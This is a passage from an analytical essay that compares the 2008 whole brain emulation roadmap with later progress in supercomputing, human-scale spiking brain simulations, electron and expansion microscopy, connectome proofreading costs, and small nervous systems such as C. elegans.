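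The Top500 list has also become a worse guide to how much computing exists. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware. Most AI clusters aren't on the list, and some of them are far larger than any system that is.

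### What a million dollars buys

Frontier passed an exaflop only three years late partly because spending on each leading supercomputer had risen. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical cost for a leading machine in the 2020s, six times what Roadrunner cost. They give 1.74 exaflops as the speed of El Capitan, the American machine that led the list before LineShine. If El Capitan cost $600 million, a million dollars bought about 3 petaflops of 64-bit computing.

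For 2025, the roadmap's commodity formula gives 1.6 petaflops per million dollars and its supercomputer formula gives about 400. The actual figure is roughly twice the first and less than a hundredth of the second. Both formulas use 2007 or 2008 dollars. Correcting for inflation would raise the actual figure by about half, which is small compared with its gap from the supercomputer formula.

From Roadrunner to El Capitan, the computing power a dollar bought grew tenfold about every 6.7 years, or every 6.3 years after adjusting for inflation. The inflation-adjusted rate is almost the same as the commodity trend of tenfold every 6.4 years. Much of the growth in the supercomputer trend came from larger budgets.

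As a result, the commodity dates have held up well. The roadmap's commodity trend has $1 billion buying the printed level 4 requirement in 2023, and Frontier met that requirement a year earlier, probably for less. If prices keep falling at the observed rate, $1 million will buy an exaflop in about 2042, the same year as in the commodity column, and $100 million will buy one around 2028, compared with 2019 in the supercomputer column.

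These figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen significant digits. AI chips get most of their speed from 16-bit or shorter numbers. xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has a theoretical peak of more than 100 exaflops at 16 bits, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. That is about a petaflop per chip. Prices vary with the buyer and the generation of chip. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, a million dollars would buy 25 petaflops. This is about sixteen times the commodity projection for 2025 and a sixteenth of the supercomputer projection.

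Nobody knows whether an emulation could run in 16-bit arithmetic throughout. A resting neuron's voltage is around −65 millivolts, and near that value a standard 16-bit number can change only in steps of about 0.06 millivolts. If the voltage should rise by 0.02 millivolts in one time step, rounding erases the change, and the same happens at the next step. Programmers can avoid this by storing the difference from the resting voltage, or by keeping running totals in 32 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues count 16-bit operations when they estimate processing needs, but assume that the model's state is stored in 32-bit numbers.

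If low precision is good enough, existing hardware can already handle level 4, since Colossus's peak is ten times the corrected requirement of 10¹⁹ FLOPS. The corrected requirement for level 5 is a hundred times higher, at 10²¹ FLOPS. 翁's article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing equals more than 15 million H100s. At a petaflop each, that is 1.5 × 10²² FLOPS, enough to emulate fifteen people at level 5 by the corrected figure, or just about enough for one by the printed figure.

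### Memory

The memory projection was much further off. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory by 2019, or 12.5 cents per gigabyte. Ordinary memory modules still cost dollars per gigabyte that year, so the projection was too optimistic by at least a factor of ten.

Supercomputer memory costs far more. El Capitan, a $600 million machine, has 5,400 terabytes, or about 9 terabytes per million dollars. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the money also pays for processors, and because El Capitan uses high-bandwidth memory, an expensive kind that sits right beside the processor.

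Each of LineShine's 22,680 nodes has 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory, according to Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*. The machine therefore holds about 13,000 terabytes, of which only about 1,450 are high-bandwidth. That total is enough for the roadmap's level 4 or level 5 model, but LineShine is the world's fastest supercomputer, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected a university department to be able to afford that much memory seven years earlier.

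Memory has also grown more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004 and find a 42,400-fold increase in speed but only a 540-fold increase in memory. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 4.3 years for speed and 7.3 years for memory.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a brain

The first simulation with as many neurons as a human brain predates the roadmap. Izhikevich describes the run, which he finished on 27 October 2005, in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* on his website. The model had 100 billion of his simplified spiking neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses, and it produced alpha and gamma rhythms like those in recordings of real brains. A cluster of 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to simulate one second, so the model ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

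The processors ran for about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles in those 50 days, which is within a factor of three of the printed level 4 requirement for simulating one second. This is another rough sign that the requirement is about right for a simple spiking model.

The cluster could not store 10¹⁵ synapses, so the program generated each neuron's connections from a random-number formula whenever it needed them and then discarded them. This works as long as the connections are random and never change. An emulation of a particular person would have to store that person's synapses, because learning has altered them and no short formula can regenerate them.

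Later runs used much bigger computers:

| Year | Computer | Neurons | Synapses | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluster of 27 processors | 100 billion | almost 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| 2012 | Sequoia | 530 billion | 1.37 × 10¹⁴ | 4 |
| 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 1.04 × 10¹³ | 4 |
| 2024 | 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 4.78 × 10¹³ | 4 |
| 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 |
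| 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 10¹⁴ | 4 |

IBM's simulation on the Sequoia supercomputer had six times as many neurons as a human brain and ran only 1,542 times slower than real time, according to *human-scale neural network simulation*, a post to a cluster computing mailing list. IBM's researchers wrote in their abstract that they had not built a biologically realistic brain. Medical Design Briefs reported that a simulation of about 1% of the brain's network on Japan's K computer took 40 minutes per simulated second, which is 2,400 times slower than real time.

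The 2024 simulation, called the Digital Brain, matched the human neuron count on a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs). Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, point out that the Digital Brain does not store individual synapses. Their own software does, and the largest network they ran had about 230 million neurons on 1,024 GPUs. From dry runs, in which a few processors built their share of the network without simulating any activity, they estimate that the European supercomputer JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses.

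The only level 5 entry is a model of the mouse cortex, which Allen Institute (2025) describes as one of the largest and most detailed simulations of an animal brain so far. It covers 86 brain regions but only about an eighth of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and it took more than 145,000 of Fugaku's nodes. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, $100 million should have bought enough computing to simulate a whole mouse brain at this level in 2022.

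### Why matching the neuron count is not emulation

The LineShine run, which used software called CerebroSim, is the most ambitious of these. Feng and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging to divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another from a second kind of scan, which follows the diffusion of water along nerve fibres. The software then drew the individual connections at random using these probabilities, and took their strengths and delays from bell curves.

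In the cortex, each block holds nearly 900,000 neurons, and below that scale CerebroSim has no information about any person's wiring. Its synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. The roadmap's level 4 includes the changing state of each synapse, so CerebroSim does not quite qualify as a level 4 human model, although it has the neuron count of one.

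To check the model's behaviour, Feng and colleagues show how 5,638 neurons from four blocks fire under settings meant to represent a healthy brain and an epileptic one. The neurons fire steadily in the healthy version and more irregularly in the epileptic one. The researchers also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that brain scanners record. The model has no senses or body, and its memory can't be tested because it contains no one's memories.

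*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets minimum conditions for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, represent the different cell types, and work on the timescale of spikes. CerebroSim and every other human-scale run lack an accurate map of the synapses, so Zanichelli and colleagues describe such runs as feasibility tests.

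The tests have established that a computer can hold and update a spiking model with as many neurons as a human brain. They do not show whether a spiking model is detailed enough, because that would require comparing a model with the brain it came from, and these models did not come from any particular brain. A random network could run perfectly at level 4 even if real brains depended on chemistry at level 6.

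### Moving the data

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than raw processing speed, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains. The human-scale models they consider need about 10 exaflops and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. The processing figure matches the corrected requirement for level 4, though some of their models are more detailed than level 4. Large AI clusters already exceed 10 exaflops on paper.

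Spiking models are difficult to run because they do very little arithmetic on each piece of data. When a neuron fires, the computer must look up thousands of synapses, fetch the state of the receiving neurons, add a small number to each, and write the results back. Those neurons may be scattered across thousands of processors.

On the K computer, each processor checked every spike in the network to see whether it concerned any of its own neurons. Markus Diesmann, one of the researchers, told R&D World that each processor therefore needed one bit of memory for every neuron in the whole model. That comes to 125 megabytes per processor for a billion neurons and more than 10 gigabytes for 86 billion, not counting the memory needed to store synapses.

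Newer software avoids this by keeping records only of the neurons that have targets on a given processor. The small size of the messages is still a problem. In CerebroSim they average 357 bytes, but the network links work efficiently only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent one at a time, the messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages that are going the same way. They also make use of the time signals take to travel in a brain. A spike is due at its target after about 75 time steps on average, so the computer can send it while calculating something else. These techniques raised performance by between 59% and 262% compared with standard communication software.

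Even so, CerebroSim sustained only 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of LineShine's Linpack score. That doesn't mean the programming is poor. On a standard test that depends on fetching scattered data, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, the best result of any machine on the list, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Linpack scores are much higher because the test does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches.

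This is a problem for dates derived from FLOPS. If a brain model can use only 1% of a machine's Linpack speed, the date slips by the time needed for a hundredfold speedup, which is about thirteen years at the rate seen since 2008. The gap may also be growing. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read its memory) has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, a tenfold increase takes 4.2 years for processing speed, 9.8 for memory bandwidth and 13.7 for the links. Links a thousand times faster, if a model needed them, would take about forty years.

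One way around some of this is to spread the work over more processors, each with its own memory, as Sandberg and Bostrom already suggested in 2008. CerebroSim shows that this works well for making a model bigger. When Feng and colleagues enlarged the model and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the main part of the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. Making a model of fixed size run faster, which real-time emulation requires, is harder. A half-brain model was 93% efficient on 9,216 nodes but only 71% on 18,432, because there was no longer enough calculation to cover the time spent on communication. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain time their run covered, so we can't tell how far from real time it was. A much smaller model by Golosio and colleagues, of parts of the macaque cortex with 4 million neurons, ran about fifteen times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

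Another way is to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it, instead of a thousand times a second as in the roadmap's count. Most neurons are silent most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such event-driven methods can cut the arithmetic by a factor of roughly 100, which would roughly cancel the loss from using only 1% of a machine's speed. The methods help less when many neurons fire at once, and they are hard to apply to the continuous equations of level 5. They also don't reduce the number of synapses the computer has to store.

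The limit at level 5 is less clear. Golosio and colleagues say that communication between nodes is the main bottleneck for simple spiking models, whereas compartment models require the computer to solve many more equations for each neuron. That would make FLOPS a better guide at level 5 than at level 4. But a 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and delays in the links limited every type of model it examined, including compartment models.

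In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations*, Igarashi (2025) repeats the roadmap's exercise with newer trends. He expects a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later than that. The gap of more than ten years between mouse and human agrees with the roadmap, but the mouse date is twelve years later than the one on the roadmap's supercomputer trend for level 5. Part of the difference arises because Igarashi's dates also take account of progress in mapping connections, classifying cells and recording their activity. He says nobody had simulated a whole human brain by 2024 because there was too little of this data and too little computing power.

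## Engineering estimates of the time needed to scan a brain

The wiring data that Igarashi found lacking has to come from microscopes. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a very large facility could slice and image a human brain in about four years, using microscopes they expected to exist within ten years. Microscopes have since become one or two hundred times faster, but the four-year estimate required a thousandfold increase. The calculation also leaves out correcting the mistakes that software makes when it traces neurons, which has turned out to be the most expensive step in mapping a brain.

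### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Light microscopes are too coarse for this work. Light spreads out as waves, so these microscopes blur together anything closer than about 250 nanometres across the image or 550 nanometres in depth, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, but the gap between its two sides is only 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest nerve fibres can't be told apart when they are bundled together. Electron microscopes can show finer detail because electrons have a much shorter wavelength than visible light, and in the 1930s they could already resolve details smaller than 10 nanometres.

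Technicians stain the preserved tissue with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes visible under an electron microscope, and embed it in hard plastic. A diamond knife then cuts it into slices about 30 to 50 nanometres thick. After the slices are imaged, software traces the neurons through the images, and people find and correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them, which includes very little information about the brain's chemistry.

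### The machines of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom compared more than a dozen ways to scan tissue. The fast methods could not resolve synapses. McCormick's knife-edge microscope, for example, could image a mouse brain in a hundred hours, but only down to about 300 nanometres. Electron microscopes had the necessary resolution but were limited by the supply of slices. In the traditional method, a technician scooped each slice off a water surface with an eyelash and placed it on a tiny grid, which was impractical for all but the smallest samples.

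Two newer methods avoided loose slices. The microscope imaged the exposed face of a block, and then either a knife inside the microscope or a beam of ions removed the top layer. This was reliable, but it destroyed each layer, so the microscope could image it only once. It was also slow, because a solid block takes up only a light stain and the microscope needed about ten microseconds per voxel to get a clear picture.

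Sandberg and Bostrom preferred the Automatic Tape-Collecting Lathe Ultramicrotome (ATLUM), a prototype from Harvard. A piece of tissue turns on a steel axle, and a diamond knife shaves off one slice per turn. The slice slides onto water and sticks to a moving plastic tape. Technicians can then stain the slices heavily, which cuts the imaging time to about one microsecond per voxel, and can image them again later. Hayworth, a workshop participant, helped develop ATLUM and supplied some of the text on electron microscopes, so the comparison was not entirely neutral.

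As a test case they took a block of 10 cubic millimetres, roughly what one would need to trace how a few dozen cells in the visual cortex of a cat or monkey come to respond to lines at a particular angle. With voxels of 5×5×50 nanometres, the block contains 8 × 10¹⁵ of them. At ten microseconds each, imaging takes about 2,000 years, and at one microsecond about 200. (The exact figures are closer to 2,500 and 250.)

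With ATLUM, a researcher could photograph the whole tape coarsely in a few days, find the cells of interest, and then photograph at full resolution only the parts that contain them. Those parts might be a thousandth of the block, which would reduce the 200 years to a few months.

### A human brain in under four years

The calculation for a human brain uses the same voxels, the size that the workshop had settled on. A brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ of them. (Elsewhere in the roadmap the number is 1.4 × 10²¹, which would fit a brain of 1.75 litres and is probably a slip.) Sandberg and Bostrom assume that only a tenth of these need full resolution, because a coarser and faster scan should be enough for the insides of cell bodies and for white matter, the long-distance cabling of the brain. They then assume 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 electron beams each, and let every beam read a million voxels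 a second, as a single beam did in 2008:

time = 1.1 × 10²⁰ / (1,000 × 1,000 × 10⁶) = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years

One beam working alone would need 3.5 million years for the same job, and 35 million to image everything at full resolution.

Slicing is also slow. An ATLUM needed about three months for 10 cubic millimetres, so a single machine would take around 35,000 years to slice a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 1,000 machines, each ten times faster than the prototype, and get 3.5 years. Imaging could start on the first tapes while the slicers were still running, so the two steps could take less than seven years in total.

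The weakest assumption here is that only a tenth of the brain's volume needs to be scanned at full resolution. In the visual cortex example, a researcher could skip most of the tissue because only about a hundred neurons matter. But an emulation needs every synapse in the brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom give no calculation to show that nine tenths of the volume contains none. If the whole brain needs full resolution, their facility would take 35 years to scan it.

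The brain would also have to go through the machines in pieces. A typical ATLUM sample was one or two millimetres wide, ten long and half a millimetre deep, so a human brain would have to be cut into roughly 180,000 of them. Every nerve fibre that crosses a cut would then have to be matched to its continuation in the next piece. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that damage along these cuts might become the main source of lost data. In McCormick's microscope, the damage was up to 5,000 nanometres wide, a hundred times the width of the thinnest fibres.

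### How many beams microscopes have reached

Most of the assumptions in this plan are about how much someone is willing to buy, but the thousand-beam microscope had to be invented. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it "appears reachable within the next ten years", which means by 2018. They thought so because chipmakers were developing machines that used hundreds or thousands of electron beams to draw finer circuits, and such a machine is very nearly a microscope.

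The forecast overestimated the number of beams. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the German company Zeiss had a 61-beam microscope by 2015 and a 91-beam model by 2019. In 2025 they still described 91 beams as the state of the art. *Morphomics via Next-generation Electron Microscopy* (2021) mentions a design with 196 beams, which is still only a fifth of the number forecast.

Speed is a more useful test, but the result depends on whether one measures short bursts or long-term averages. A thousand beams, each reading a million voxels a second, would read a billion voxels a second in total. The 91-beam microscope reads 3.6 billion a second in short bursts, because each beam has become about forty times faster. Averaged over months of continuous operation, the rate is 100 to 200 million a second, because a microscope spends much of its time moving the sample, changing it or waiting for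 repair.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) collects the speeds and prices of microscopes that laboratories have used. One team imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 326 days on a 61-beam microscope, with slices from a tape-collecting machine similar to ATLUM. Given the voxel size, that is about 67 million voxels a second, or 1.1 million per beam. The roadmap was therefore almost exactly right about the speed of one beam in practice, and the whole shortfall comes from using fewer beams than it expected.

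| Microscope | Beams | Voxels per second, sustained | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used with ATLUM, 2008 | 1 | 1 million | not given |
| Forecast for 2018 | 1,000 | 1 billion | not given |
| Used on the human sample | 61 | 67 million | $4 million |
| Best multi-beam model, 2025 | 91 | 100–200 million | up to $10 million |
| Princeton transmission microscope (projected) | 1 | 134 million | $500,000 |

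If progress continues at its average pace since 2008, multi-beam microscopes will sustain a billion voxels a second some time between 2030 and 2034, twelve to sixteen years later than estimated.

The last row of the table describes the transmission microscope, which Sandberg and Bostrom had more or less ruled out. It sends electrons through the slice to a camera, which records many voxels at once. In 2008 nobody could load its fragile grids automatically, although they suggested in passing that a tape with slots might work. A very similar system, called GridTape, now exists. Collins and colleagues report that researchers at Princeton adapted four second-hand transmission microscopes so that the beam covers nine neighbouring areas before the sample has to move. The researchers estimate that the four could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days if they ran 65% of the time. Each would then be as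 fast as a 91-beam microscope, at an eighth of the price of the 61-beam model.

### The connectomes so far

In 1986, researchers in Cambridge published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. They had traced every neuron by hand. The connectome of an adult fruit fly followed almost forty years later.

| Sample | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system (1986) | about 300 | complete |
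| Female fruit fly, brain (2024) | 139,255 | complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord (2026) | 166,700 | complete |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ (2025) | about 120,000 | a small fraction |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ (2024) | about 16,000 | 104 neurons |

The female fly brain required 21 million microscope images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Proofreading began in 2019, and the finished connectome appeared in *Nature* in October 2024, according to the project's website, FlyWire. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents a fully proofread map of the male that includes the optic lobes and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. It is the first fly connectome with an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. The published version, described in MRC Laboratory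 of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), sorts the neurons into 11,710 types.

Larval zebrafish should be next. Zanichelli and colleagues report that several laboratories have imaged a whole larval brain in enough detail to see synapses, and that proofreading was still under way in 2025. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one of these fish while it was alive, before its brain was imaged. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) expected that fish's connectome to be ready in 2026.

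The mouse and human samples are much larger by volume than a fly brain, which is less than a fiftieth of a cubic millimetre. Software has detected 523 million synapses in the mouse sample, but nobody has finished proofreading either sample. The human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron, in 2025 dollars, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. On average, that is a tenfold fall every 17 or 18 years. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. At the past rate, the cost would reach that level around 2095. Even that date is optimistic, because a zebrafish larva's neurons are far smaller than a person's. In their online summary, however, Zanichelli and colleagues show the cost heading towards $1 by 2030.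 That hundredfold fall in about five years would require a break from the past trend, which would have to come from improvements in proofreading.

### Proofreading

Tracing software can mistakenly break one neuron into several pieces or join pieces of different neurons. Even rare mistakes add up, because a nerve fibre passes through so many slices. With slices 20 nanometres apart, one millimetre of fibre crosses 50,000 images. If the software makes one mistake per 10,000 images, it will make five in that millimetre, and any of them can attach a whole branch, with all its synapses, to the wrong cell.

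A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, according to Schons, and a mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches, can take 40 hours or more. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology says the male fly connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron, close to Schons's figure. At 40 hours each, proofreading a mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million working years.

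In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published an estimate of the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, the estimate was $200–300 million for imaging, which would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. The whole project might take 17 years. Proofreading would therefore account for at least 96% of the cost. The share could be higher still, because Schons puts the current cost of proofreading rodent neurons at about $1,000 each, or $70 billion for a mouse.

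The 2008 calculation includes nothing like this. Sandberg and Bostrom knew that tracing by hand was impossible on this scale. They cited a rate of one to two hours per cubic micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre each way), so a cubic millimetre would take at least a billion hours. They expected software to do the tracing instead. Existing algorithms for finding cell outlines seemed to them to work reasonably well, and they expected computers to eventually become fast enough to interpret the images.

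The roadmap correctly predicted that software would take over the tracing, and the fly connectomes would have been impossible without it. But the roadmap attributes the remaining difficulty to a lack of computing power, when the problem was that the software wasn't accurate enough. Software that is right 99.99% of the time still leaves far more mistakes in a map of a mammal's brain than people can feasibly fix.

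### What could replace the proofreaders

The most direct remedy is better software, such as PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. It was trained on thousands of finished neuron reconstructions to recognise the shape of a real neuron. Before joining two fragments, it scores whether the result has plausible branches and proportions, and it rejects joins that no real neuron would have. Schons reports that this reduces human proofreading about eightyfold, bringing the rate to 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a proofreader can now check at least 67,000 times as much tissue per hour as someone could trace by hand in 2008.

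An eightyfold saving would bring Wellcome's $7–21 billion down to about $90–260 million, roughly the cost of the imaging. If the starting cost is $1,000 per neuron, the same saving would leave a total of nearly $900 million.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the sample instead. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, and the tissue swells with it. After a sixteenfold expansion, two points 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to separate them. In 2025 a team used this method to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as with electron microscopy, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The method also works with fluorescent labels, so the same scan can show which molecules are at a synapse. But the microscope read 17 million voxels a second, and the piece of tissue was only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

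Light microscopes can also detect colour, which makes molecular barcodes possible. Each neuron makes a random combination of marker proteins, and stains turn the combination into a colour code. If two fragments have the same code, they probably belong to the same cell, even when a damaged slice separates them. Brainbow, an early version from 2007, could produce about a hundred distinguishable colours, but its labelling was uneven, so the far end of a nerve fibre could look different from its cell body. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing a newer version for the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this version as unproven at scale.

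X-rays could reduce the amount of slicing because they pass through much thicker tissue. Researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but this requires a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator with long waiting lists. The method is also still far too slow to scan a whole brain.

### The first mouse brain

Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Either figure is a small fraction of Wellcome's estimate from three years earlier. The difference comes almost entirely from assuming that proofreading will become nearly automatic. Nobody has yet combined the three methods on a whole mammalian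 brain.

Current projects are more modest. BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain (about 17 cubic millimetres) by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033. The 2028 target is not much more than the volume that Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2008 as a reasonable near-term goal, although they meant only a thousandth of it to be imaged in full detail.

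Some experienced researchers have other priorities. Davi Bock, whose laboratory imaged the female fly brain, has a $19 million project that will offer the same technology to biologists who want to compare many small samples. The Transmitter reports that Bock does not plan to look for another "Mount Everest" to map.

### The human case at current speeds and prices

If the facility proposed in 2008 used a thousand of the best multi-beam microscopes of 2025, it would take 17 to 35 years to image a tenth of a human brain, instead of the projected time of under four years. Imaging the whole brain would take 170 to 350 years. At $4 million each, the microscopes would cost $4 billion, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that maintaining them for three to five years costs about as much as buying them.

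More microscopes would shorten the scan. With the Princeton design, running 65% of the time, imaging a whole human brain in four years would take about 120,000 microscopes and cost $60 billion. If a tenth of the brain is enough, it would take 12,000 microscopes and cost $6 billion. Collins and colleagues estimate that $100 million worth of microscopes, or 200 of the Princeton machines, would need 1,667 years. Their figure seems to assume that the machines never stop. If they ran 65% of the time, they would need about 2,400 years.

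The estimated time for slicing has fallen since the roadmap. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 tape-collecting machines could slice a human brain in 11.4 years, so 1,000 would need 2.3 years, less than the roadmap's 3.5. This calculation combines one machine's slices per day with another's slice size, so the real time may be longer. Even so, slicing is unlikely to be the step that delays a project.

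Storing the images would be expensive but probably manageable. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 206 exabytes (206 million terabytes), which would require $2.3 billion worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. They assume voxels of 18 nanometres, close to the largest size that still allows neurons to be traced. Zanichelli and colleagues expect ten times as much data or more, which would cost $22–31 billion to store at the same price. But compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold, and as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out, a facility can delete the images of each region once it has traced the neurons there.

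Proofreading is the main obstacle. At PATHFINDER's rate, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about 9 million working years. At $25 an hour, the rate implied by paying $1,000 for a neuron that takes 40 hours, this would cost around $450 billion. For 10,000 proofreaders to finish in four years, the software would have to improve by another factor of more than 200. Barcodes may not help much, because neurons have to make the marker proteins while they are alive. A person would need some kind of genetic treatment before death, so the method wouldn't work on brains that have already been preserved.

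Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that, assuming current equipment prices and essentially automated proofreading. The estimate multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, which is close to the ratio of human to mouse neurons. But imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the imaging part of the estimate could be less than half of what it should be.

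Expansion microscopy might make the imaging much cheaper. Based on the speed of an existing light microscope, Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million worth of these microscopes could image a human brain expanded 4.5-fold in 34 years. By the same arithmetic, about 2,800 of them could do it in four years for $850 million, a small fraction of the cost with electron microscopes. Nobody has tried combining this microscope with this expansion, and there is still no good way to cut expanded tissue into pieces that fit under a microscope. Some other microscopes would need a 24-fold expansion, which would make a human brain more than 3.5 metres long.

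Collins and colleagues think either approach could produce a mouse connectome within about a decade. For the human brain, they consider electron microscopy unlikely to succeed for a very long time. They estimate that expansion microscopy would take roughly 25 to 50 years (2049 to 2074), but call this highly uncertain. Two of the three, Huffman and Koene, attended the 2007 workshop, so this caution comes from people who want emulation to happen.

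## Turning a scan into a working model: the evidence from small nervous systems

A complete, fully proofread connectome records which neurons connect, but a working model also requires knowing how each neuron responds to its inputs and how each synapse behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no trend line or date for working this out. Their dates are for hardware, and apply to emulation only if this problem has been solved by then.

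Sandberg and Bostrom thought mathematical models of neurons would need only "relatively business-as-usual development", while inferring the properties of particular neurons and synapses from a scan would need "a research push". They also saw no obstacle in 2008 to attempting an emulation of an invertebrate. The worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly are good tests of these expectations, because both now have complete connectomes and nervous systems small enough that computing power is not the problem. Nobody has emulated either animal as of December 2026.

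### What a still image leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shape of each neuron and the position of each synapse. A model also needs the quantities in this table, which are harder to get.

| Quantity | What it determines | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a synapse | Whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell | Often the sign, from the synapse's shape |
| Strength of a synapse | How much it excites or inhibits | A rough indication, from its size |
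| Ion channels | How the cell turns inputs into spikes | Sometimes the type of cell, from its shape |
| Modulating chemicals | How the whole circuit's behaviour shifts | The packets that hold them, but not which cells respond |
| Learning rules | How strengths change with experience | Almost nothing |

A synapse's size is an unreliable guide to its strength. Many synapses are "silent", meaning they lack a certain type of receptor and have no normal effect until activity switches them on. They look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope, so Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that a scan might have to detect the receptor itself with a chemical label.

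Ion channels are also difficult because an error in one channel spoils the result unless the others happen to compensate. When researchers fitted compartment models to recordings of real neurons, they found that different mixtures of channels could produce the same activity, but the mixtures that worked formed narrow sets. A connectome contains only the shape of each cell, while one database of cortical neurons from the time described each cell by 234 measurements of its shape, 135 electrical measurements and 51 measurements of its genes.

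A model without learning rules might behave normally for a while. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such a model of a human brain would resemble a person with severe amnesia, confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

### The milestones from worm to human

The roadmap sets out milestones for the whole route to brain emulation, again without dates. Before any emulation, researchers would show that they can deduce function from a scan, and would compile a complete inventory of one small nervous system. For *C. elegans*, the inventory would include the electrical properties of every cell and synapse as well as the wiring. Researchers would then automate the steps from tissue sample to running model.

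Researchers would first emulate an animal like *C. elegans*, in which every individual has the same set of neurons. They would then move on to an insect or a snail, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal, and finally a human. The emulated insect or snail would have to be able to learn. If researchers trained the animal before scanning it, they could also check whether the emulation remembered the training.

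Another milestone is "organism simulation", which combines a nervous system, a body and an environment but relies on data typical of the species instead of a scan of one individual. Sandberg and Bostrom do not count this as emulation. Most worm and fly models since 2008 are organism simulations in this sense.

### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986. The map combines five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which connect cells electrically, but does not show how strong these connections are. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that detailed electrical measurements were still missing, probably because the worm's neurons are so small.

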